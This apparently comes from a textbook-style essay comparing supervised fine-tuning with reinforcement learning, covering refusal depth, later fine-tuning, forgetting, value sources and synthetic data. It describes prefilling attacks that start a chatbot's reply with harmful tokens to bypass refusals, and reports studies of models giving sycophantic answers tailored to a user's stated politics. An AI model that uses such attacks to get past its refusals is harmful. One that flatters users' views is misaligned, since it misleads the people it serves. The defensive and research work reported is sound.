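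Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied models that can't reproduce the demonstrator, as when a small model imitates a much stronger one. Training on next tokens can then produce a model far worse than the best one available, and the gap grows with the length of the answer. If the best available model has a squared distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator, the trained model's could be on the order of 0.1 for answers of 100 tokens. Step-by-step corrections from a teacher have the same limitation, because they help a learner in an unfamiliar situation but can't give it abilities beyond its capacity.

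A chatbot can often write a thousand tokens without becoming incoherent, so the quadratic bound is a poor forecast of its errors. The bound better describes the worst case, in which one early token determines everything after it.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

Refusals come close to that worst case. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much chatbot training had changed two older models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, at each position in an answer.

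The researchers took 330 harmful instructions and had an altered version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. They gave the chat model and its base model the same instruction x and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer y, then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token:

Dₖ = KL( p_chat(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

Dₖ measures how much training changed the model's behaviour at position k. For both models, Dₖ was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

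Two further tests support this reading. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore pass an ordinary safety test by learning little more than how to begin a refusal. The chat version gave no harmful answers when it wrote its own opening. When the researchers began its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with the first 40 tokens, 57.0% of the time. Several kinds of attack work by keeping a model from opening with its usual refusal.

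Qi and colleagues argue that neither stage of training teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates people, who wouldn't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because by then the model nearly always opens with a refusal, so few of its samples contain the start of a harmful answer to penalise. A model that starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and always finishes it, would score almost perfectly on a test that lets it write its own opening.

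### Examples that turn back

To fill this gap, the researchers wrote 256 recovery examples, each combining a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer and a refusal. An invented answer to the shoplifting question in this style is "First, choose a busy time of day and I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The refusal came at the start in half of the training draws and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the other half. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model read the harmful beginning but wasn't trained to write it. They also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the chat model's own answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

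After this training, Llama 2 continued a harmful answer from its first five tokens 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. When given the first 40 tokens, it continued 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The success rates of two other types of attack fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that test doesn't measure whether false refusals increased.

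Recovery examples apply part of DAgger's idea by showing the right action in a bad situation. However, the bad situations came from another model's harmful answers rather than Llama 2's own mistakes. This may be one reason the protection was strongest against the kind of answer opening Llama 2 had been trained on.

Later work has found other ways to get models to refuse deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version. Across three models, the staged version raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) showed that a model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful content deep in an answer, most clearly when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The model seems to have the information it needs to refuse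 late in an answer, but ordinary training hasn't taught it to use that information to refuse.

### Losing refusals in later training

Companies often take a finished chatbot and fine-tune it for a narrow job. Even harmless examples may weaken its refusals, because they teach it to begin every reply by doing what the user asked. Qi and colleagues trained the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on three ordinary datasets and measured how often they gave harmful answers afterwards. They also tested a protected version of supervised fine-tuning, which limits how much training can change the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a reply.

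| Later training data | Llama 2, standard SFT | Llama 2, protected SFT | Gemma, standard SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Gemma barely changed, so fine-tuning on harmless examples doesn't always affect a model's safety. A company can check for an effect cheaply by running the same safety test before and after fine-tuning.

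Protected SFT multiplies the gradient for each token by a weight:

w = 2σ(β[log p_old − log p_new])

Here p_old is the probability that the original chatbot gave the demonstrated token, p_new is its probability under the model in training, and σ is the function from the reward model's loss. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more probable. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is 0.02 if β is 2, but still 0.89 if β is 0.1. The opening therefore stays close to the original, while the rest of the answer can change.

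The protection slightly lowered the quality score for summaries, from 51.7 to 50.1, and lowered accuracy on mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. After training on 100 deliberately harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the protection, compared with 88.9% with standard SFT. However, a company can impose this loss function only if it runs the fine-tuning itself, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can use the standard one.

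The remedies tried so far have side effects. LookAhead Tuning, a newer method, shows the model part of each answer in advance so that fine-tuning does less to change how the model begins its answers. Wu, Tong and colleagues reproduced it in their comparison of refusal training methods. On a Qwen model, it raised refusals of disguised harmful requests from 22.1% to 42.7%, but it also raised false refusals from 25.7% to 50.6% and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge exam from 70.1% to 60.8%. They used it to teach refusals, so these figures don't measure how well it preserves refusals during unrelated training.

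Training on reasoning can do a different kind of damage by weakening a model's refusals. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained three base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. All three then gave harmful answers substantially more often. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning caused a much smaller increase. Before training, the models often refused briefly. After training with the reasoning, they would begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then answer. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with the reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before either kind of training.

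These were base models, so the refusals that the training weakened came from pretraining. A chatbot with safety training might keep refusing more reliably. If it doesn't, protecting the first five tokens is unlikely to help, because the model changes course later, in the middle of its reasoning.

### Memorising and generalising

Reinforcement learning avoids the basic mismatch in imitation because the model trains on answers it wrote itself, including those that began badly. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two methods and used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model.

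In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards arithmetically to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through city streets, which used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. Both methods started from the same briefly fine-tuned model and used equal computing power.

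| Accuracy under the new rule | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Streets, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

On the street task, SFT almost destroyed an ability the model already had. Reinforcement learning produced a small gain on the card game.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that renamed the commands 1 to 4. The fine-tuned Qwen model never succeeded. But when the researchers gave it the new prompt and scored its answers by the old commands, it succeeded 93% of the time. It had learned to play, but also to ignore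 the instructions, which had been the same in every training example.

The researchers tried the obvious correction, varying the commands in the training prompts. They also tried adding written-out reasoning to the answers. The table gives Qwen's success rates. The hardest version of the task has a larger grid and a second box.

| Training | Usual commands | Commands 1 to 4 | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
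| Answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Answers only, varied commands | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning, varied commands | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

This explains most of Chu and colleagues' result. The examples were underspecified because they fitted both "follow the stated rule" and "use the usual rule". It is weaker evidence that imitation can replace reinforcement learning, because the demonstrations with reasoning came from a model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning.

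Other critics say the amount of training matters. Ren and colleagues found that after one pass through their mathematics examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had gained little on some other subjects and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Many experiments stop before this recovery. The recovery also depended on the model and the examples. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing, and training the larger model on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered its coding score to 20.4%.

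Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes eight answers to each problem, while SFT trains it on one. When a Qwen model was trained only on mathematics, reinforcement learning raised its average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per problem produced a lower score. SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning when it used the same number of correct answers, about 39,000, and matched it when it used all 138,000 answers, most of them wrong. The wrong answers may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were right.

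SFT on the best dataset beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of that dataset came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning finds, though it doesn't give developers a way to find it without reinforcement learning.

### Forgetting

The source of the answers also affects what a model loses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small Qwen chatbot on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and tracked its scores on unrelated tests. Those scores hardly changed as the model improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but with SFT it lost some of its older abilities with each improvement.

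The "large dog" example, in which the model gave "big" a probability of 0.90 and "large" 0.10, shows how this could happen. If repeated demonstrations with "large" reversed the two probabilities, the KL divergence from the original model would be 1.76 at that position. Reinforcement learning gives both words the same reward, so on average the reward does not shift their probabilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits, and 71% in language models. In the toy problem, they could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behaviour, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused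 about as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. So imitation causes extra forgetting when the examples are far from what the model would have written, as examples written by contractors often are.

Some researchers have changed the SFT loss to keep the model closer to its starting point. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that restrains large updates. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by the token's probability, and report better results than standard SFT in mathematics and coding. The model then learns less from tokens to which it gives a low probability. For a first token with a probability of 0.05, the gradient falls from 0.95 to about 0.05. This is sensible when the example only words something differently than the model would, but a refusal's first token is also improbable, and the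 example has to teach that token.

### Choosing between them

As with code, imitation has to come first when the model can't yet produce anything worth rewarding. Chu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their base model without SFT, and every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies that the scoring program couldn't use. Imitation also suits small models that can copy a stronger one. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites evidence that small models can learn to reason better this way than through reinforcement learning. Imitation is also often the only practical way to teach a tone or a policy that no program can score.

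Once a model sometimes succeeds at a task and a reliable test can score its answers, training it on its own outputs works better than training it on human examples, especially if it has to keep its other abilities. Developers usually train on examples first and then on the model's own outputs, and the first stage should be short. When Chu and colleagues started from a model that had been given too much supervised fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its ability to follow new rules.

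An expert's corrections are useful when the model makes mistakes that a demonstrator wouldn't think to write about and no automatic score exists. But they are expensive, because the expert has to review new attempts after every round of training. A stronger model can do this more cheaply. In on-policy distillation, the weaker model writes an answer and the stronger model supplies its own probabilities for each token, so the weaker model gets guidance in the situations it reaches itself.

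In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model light SFT on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful requests, then reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests. This model balanced safety against false refusals better than models given further SFT or direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, with the same prompts and similar computing power. The mixture was also important, because when the researchers rewarded only safety on harmful requests, the model's reasoning deteriorated and it refused harmless requests as well.

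## Whose values the model ends up with

Imitation and reinforcement learning both depend on somebody's judgement of what a good answer is. Whose judgement it is hardly matters when a program can check the answer, but matters much more when a user asks about abortion or immigration.

Ouyang and colleagues discussed this problem in the InstructGPT paper. They had trained the model on the preferences of a specific group of people, they wrote, and they did not claim that these were the right people. They named several influences:

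- the contractors, most of whom were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia
- the researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions
- OpenAI's customers, whose prompts affected what the model practised
- the pretraining text and the training method

The customers were themselves an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Their prompts made up only about 11% of the demonstration data, but all of the roughly 31,000 prompts used in reinforcement learning. Customers' interests can also conflict with those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its website as long as possible, which those people may not want.

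The contractors' influence is hard to separate from the researchers' because OpenAI chose contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, then gave them the researchers' instructions. A demonstration written by a contractor in Manila is therefore poor evidence of what people in Manila think. Contractors had the most freedom where the instructions left a choice open.

Few demonstrations dealt directly with moral questions. According to labels on the training prompts, 8.6% asked for opinionated content and 0.3% asked for a moral judgement. That 0.3% would be about 40 of the 12,725 examples. Most of what the model learned about values from demonstrations must have come indirectly, through the answers' tone, emphasis and unstated assumptions.

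### Would other contractors have made a difference?

The nearest thing to a test is the experiment described earlier. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the fifth of the team left out of training 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted the choices of contractors in the training data about as well as another contractor could.

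This shows that OpenAI could have replaced a fifth of the team with similar people without changing much. But the left-out contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the experiment can't show what would have happened with a very different team, such as American pensioners or Nigerian lawyers.

The overall percentage could also hide strong disagreement about values. Only 1.1% of the ranking prompts asked for a moral judgement. If the left-out contractors had exactly the opposite preferences on those prompts, accuracy on them would fall from 72.4% to 27.6%, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.5 points, less than the 0.9-point margin of error. Exactly opposite preferences on the 7.7% of prompts that asked for opinionated content would lower overall accuracy by 3.4 points, not much more than the 2.8-point drop that OpenAI observed.

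The second group of contractors, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. This suggests that the model is useful to people outside the original team, but it is a weak test of values, because people with opposite politics can agree that a chatbot should answer the question. A better test would be to have two very different groups answer the same prompts under the same instructions, then train a separate model on each group's answers.

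### The dispute over "delve"

Vocabulary is easier to count than values, so it might show contractors' influence more clearly. In April 2024, Alex Hern of the *Guardian* suggested that ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve" might come from its annotators. Companies such as OpenAI often outsource data annotation to countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low, and formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary (Willison, 2024). Many Nigerians had already taken offence when the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing.

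Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research. The use of "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. It was one of 21 words that had become much more common without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT also overused when it wrote abstracts.

Juzek and Ward then checked a collection of texts from different national varieties of English, and found no evidence that these words were especially common in any of them. This counts against Hern's explanation, but only a little, because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in PubMed in 2020. If it is about as rare in general English, a sample of that size would contain it once or not at all. Even if a variety used it five times as often, we would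 expect only about three examples in its sample.

Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with ChatGPT. If so, experiments run after ChatGPT became famous can't easily show what annotators liked in 2022.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared a Llama base model with its chatbot version and listed the words the chatbot used more, such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They then asked 400 people, 90% of them from Africa, to choose between abstracts of similar length and content. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of about 4,000 choices favoured the abstract with more of the listed words.

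That result is weaker than it first appears. It is highly significant in a simple test, but the researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. The figures they report for that model imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. The study had no comparison group from Britain or America, so it can't show that Africans like these words more than other people do. It also left out every abstract containing "delve", to avoid the backlash against the word.

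If the preference is real, however, training could greatly exaggerate it. Suppose reinforcement learning fully maximised InstructGPT's reward, including the KL penalty. The probability of each answer would then be

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

with the same symbols as in the formula for the KL penalty, and β again at 0.02. If people prefer one version of a text 52.4% of the time, its score should be higher by log(0.524 / 0.476), or 0.096. The odds of the model writing that version instead of the other would rise by a factor of e^(0.096/0.02), or about 120. Real training stops well short of this, but a preference too slight for any annotator to notice could still become a very noticeable habit.

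Hern's explanation remains possible but unproven. Juzek and Ward also suggest that hurried annotators anywhere might treat certain words as a sign of quality. The comparison between Llama models cannot separate the effect of ratings from that of demonstrations, because the chatbot version was trained on both. A demonstrator who wrote "delve" would have taught the word more directly than a rater who preferred answers containing it, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how often that happened. About half of the InstructGPT contractors answered OpenAI's survey, and their nationalities included Filipino, Bangladeshi and Zimbabwean but not Nigerian, though ChatGPT's later contractors may have been quite different.

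### The people who write the rules

An answer from InstructGPT shows more directly how the few researchers who write the contractors' instructions can influence a model. Someone asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would almost certainly explode, but InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately because it depended on the size, weight and density of the cannonball, among other things. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, a reasonable value that means being willing to admit uncertainty.

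Instructions can also correct for the assumptions of the people who follow them. OpenAI told contractors in the final evaluation not to assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" means the president of the United States. Without that instruction, an American contractor might never have noticed making these assumptions.

Developers now publish some of their rules, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that anyone writing rules for political questions must decide which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve a hearing and how to treat a user who disagrees. Annotators then use some of their own judgement when they apply the rules.

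To see what such decisions lead to, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with products from six developers. The user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question about one of five topics and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the products behaved very differently:

- GPT took a position and matched it to the user's.
- Gemma, from Google, declined to take a position with anyone.
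- Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and did not adjust it to please them.
- Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

All six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so all of them could take sides. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held the same position regardless of who asked.

The developers probably pretrained their models on much of the same web text, so these differences are good evidence that companies' later choices matter. The differences can't be attributed specifically to demonstrations, because the finished products also have system prompts and filters. A company can also change the result quickly. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals.

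### Measuring a model's opinions

Researchers often measure a model's politics by giving it questions from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) used 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, so that models' answers could be compared directly with those of different groups of Americans. The answers from text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's models at the time, showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is more unanimous than any large group of people, including Biden's own supporters.

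Reinforcement learning could produce this kind of unanimity. If annotators chose an approving answer over a disapproving one 60% of the time, the two answers' scores would differ by 0.41. With β at 0.02, the formula above would multiply the odds of approval by several hundred million. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't push the model toward unanimity in this way, because its loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the demonstrators did.

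The comparison with human groups usually uses the Wasserstein distance. For a question whose answers have an order, this measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to make the model's distribution of answers match the group's. The invented figures below are for a question about a president and give the distance as a share of the largest possible one.

| | Strongly approve | Approve | Disapprove | Strongly disapprove | Distance from model |
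|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Democrats | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Republicans | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0.73 |

The model counts as closer to Democrats, even though 60% of Democrats don't give the same answer. A model can therefore be "closer to Democrats" without answering as a typical Democrat would.

Newer tests still find that most models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the latest. Each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the most partisan ones. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play over several exchanges instead of poll questions, found that seven of eight models leaned left. Grok leaned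 slightly right, but the lean was not statistically significant.

Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated 500 of the most partisan questions with an introduction: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to 85–93%. Introducing the user as a university researcher changed little.

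The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left by the Wasserstein measure. The models started on the left and had less room to move further in that direction, so the difference doesn't show that they defer more to conservatives. The wording was also slightly ambiguous, and a model might have taken it as a request to answer as a conservative would. Still, a shift this large makes it hard to treat a model's score on an ordinary poll as its fixed political position.

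The researchers also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When that person gave no introduction, the models chose the answer most associated with Democrats 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models assume a test comes from an academic and adjust to that person's supposed views. A model's account of its reasons may not be accurate, so these replies are weaker evidence than the change in the models' answers.

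The user's own views also influence a model's answers, because models tend to agree with the user, a habit called sycophancy. The usual explanation is that annotators prefer answers that agree with them, and preference training passes this on to the model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests that the habit can start before preference training. After midtraining, one model sided with the user's stated opinion about 96% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

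The same paper reports another kind of sycophancy in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. After midtraining, the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 24.5% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 53.4%, and preference training then lowered it to 48.0%. In this model at least, the example answers encouraged the habit more than preference training did.

### When the stances form

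The best evidence on when in training a model acquires its values comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who tracked the stances a model expressed at each stage. From questions that people in 75 countries had put to chatbots, they selected 550 that called for a judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics. The model answered every question five times at each stage, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

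The researchers measure the model's values by averaging the probability of each stance across a topic's questions. They subtract the average at the start of a training stage from the average at the end to find how much that stage changed the values.

They fine-tuned four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two public datasets. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 72.3% of the examples on related topics were neutral. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive. A small Llama model trained on WildChat became much more neutral about immigration, as described earlier. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and its probability of a supportive one by 0.15. The makers of these datasets mainly wanted models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views on immigration.

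Ordinary preference training had little further effect, mostly because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same side and differed more in length, tone and style. When the pairs took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation strongly reinforced a stance that fine-tuning had already made common, but moved the model only part of the way towards an uncommon one.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values. This fits the order in which stances changed in these models and datasets, but the changes may not all have been changes in values. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often gave noncommittal replies, so the model may partly have learned a habit of listing both sides. Models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the experiment doesn't measure how much contractors pass on their own opinions.

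Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides similar but informal evidence from much larger models. Researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of two Gemini models. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the finished products on tests of refusals, cheating and moral dilemmas. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other companies' models, and they didn't test political opinions.

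Developers may not be able to find the fine-tuning examples that produce a trait. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly. Examples can also affect opinions on subjects they never mention. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that models trained to prefer certain sports teams gave different political answers, though in no clear partisan direction. The training may simply have taught them to express opinions, or made them less coherent.

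### What pretraining contributes

Bhatia and colleagues did not analyse pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined it in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using other models to classify samples of the training documents for several open models. The table gives their results for OLMo 3, the only one of these models with public data for every stage they studied.

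| Training stage | Documents with a political leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Midtraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Preference training | 2.3% | 4.46 |

The fine-tuning data contained proportionally less political material, but it was much more one-sided. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment, so fine-tuning can't have created that lean. The base model was less consistent, though, and its stance on two of the issues wasn't statistically significant.

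Ceron and colleagues also found that the stances in the training data closely matched those of the models. Across the eight issues, the correlation was 0.92 between the main pretraining data and the base model, and 0.96 between the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model. These figures can't show which data caused the lean. The stances in different pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match even a dataset it had never trained on.

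The two sets of results are compatible. Pretraining seems to give a model a wide range of views and an overall leaning, while fine-tuning strongly affects which of those views the assistant expresses and how often. This fits Solaiman and Dennison's explanation of how 80 written answers could change GPT-3. On this account, demonstrators and the people who write their instructions have more influence than their small datasets suggest, but they are choosing among views the model has already learned.

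### Proposals for changing whose values count

Juzek and Ward suggest that developers could recruit a more diverse group of people to rate answers, and the same argument applies to the people who write them. A wider group would be more likely to notice assumptions that a narrow one shares. At present, disagreement can easily go unseen. For example, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money.

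The main difficulty is that a representative workforce doesn't produce a representative model. If everyone follows the same instructions, the answers will mostly reflect those instructions. If writers are free to disagree, and 60% support a policy while the rest oppose it, supervised fine-tuning will push the model towards supporting it in 60% of its answers and opposing it in 40%. Users would get one side or the other by chance instead of a fair account of both. Preference training on the same people's judgements would push the model towards giving the majority's answer almost every time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects them, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

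The public could also help write the rules. This could have a wider effect than changing the workforce, because the same rules guide every contractor. It would also give a say to people who never use a chatbot but are affected by those who do. Timoneda argues that society should debate who develops these political policies and how, since no outsider currently checks their political content.

But participation doesn't remove disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues point out that no single system can match everyone's preferences or make compromises that everybody would endorse. Someone would still have to choose the questions, combine the answers and turn them into instructions for particular cases. A majority might also want the model to treat an unwelcome fact as a matter of opinion.

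Publishing the rules requires less of the public and is easier to do. Readers can object to a published specification, compare it with a competitor's and check whether a model follows it. Ceron and colleagues also want developers to document their training data, so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to its source. They don't call for an equal balance of left-wing and right-wing views, which they think could mean including views such as the defence of Nazism.

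But a specification describes what a developer intends, and many of a model's values may be unintended. The Alpaca examples made a model more supportive of immigration without anyone having to write a rule in favour of it. Developers also disclose only part of what they do, so an outsider usually can't tell whether an answer came from the demonstrations, a system prompt or a filter. Publishing a specification is therefore most useful alongside independent tests, repeated for each new version. Even then, people learn about a company's choices but gain no power to change them.

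Ouyang and colleagues also raise the possibility of models that different groups could adjust to their own values. This would avoid forcing one answer on everyone, and it suits matters of taste and custom. A religious school and a sexual health clinic, for example, could reasonably want different answers to the same question.

The strongest argument against it is that one group's model can affect people outside the group. An adjustable model could also tell users whatever they already believe. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that models already do some of this without being asked, after a single sentence about the user's politics. Grok accommodated users on gun control even when they had revealed nothing about their views on it. Users can't see this happening, and Timoneda warns of its effects on polarisation and political knowledge.

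A developer could reduce these risks by making the adjustment visible, leaving it off unless the user turns it on, and excluding questions of established fact. Most of the products in Timoneda's experiment already treated questions about pizza differently from questions about climate change. It is harder to decide how to classify a question such as abortion, which people dispute partly because they disagree about whether it is a matter of personal values.

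## When models write the examples instead of people

Models now write many of the demonstrations that contractors would have written in 2022. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way on these synthetic demonstrations, because the loss depends only on the words of the answer. But developers need another way to get good answers, and people influence those answers at different points.

### Revising answers against written principles

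Anthropic published the best-known early method in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a chatbot that would turn down harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and had it correct its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke it. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
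2. A fixed instruction asks what is harmful about this answer. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks for a rewrite. The new answer advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk.
4. A program repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce four revisions, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random.
5. The researchers fine-tune a base model on the original prompts and the revised answers.

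People wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. The researchers also sampled two answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people. Models wrote about a million answers for this stage, while people wrote only a few worked examples to show the format.

The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without a critique, so the improvement probably came mostly from the instruction to rewrite.

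In a second stage, a model replaced people in judging which of two answers was less harmful, using a principle as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these judgements and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness.

### Keeping the best of many answers

A developer can also sample several answers and keep the best, a method called rejection sampling. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five, and the check used to select answers passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then about one in six passing answers will be wrong.

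Checks are most reliable for code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes collecting programs for graphics chips, rejecting any that failed to compile or gave wrong results, and keeping the fastest. Ordinary conversation has no such test, so NVIDIA's researchers sampled several answers from GLM-5, another developer's model, and used a reward model to choose one.

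The model that writes the examples is often stronger than the one being trained on them. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI took most of its reasoning examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training the model further on answers from Qwen3 32B made its performance worse. The same kind of answers helped in preference training, where the researchers paired them with much worse ones from a tiny Qwen model.

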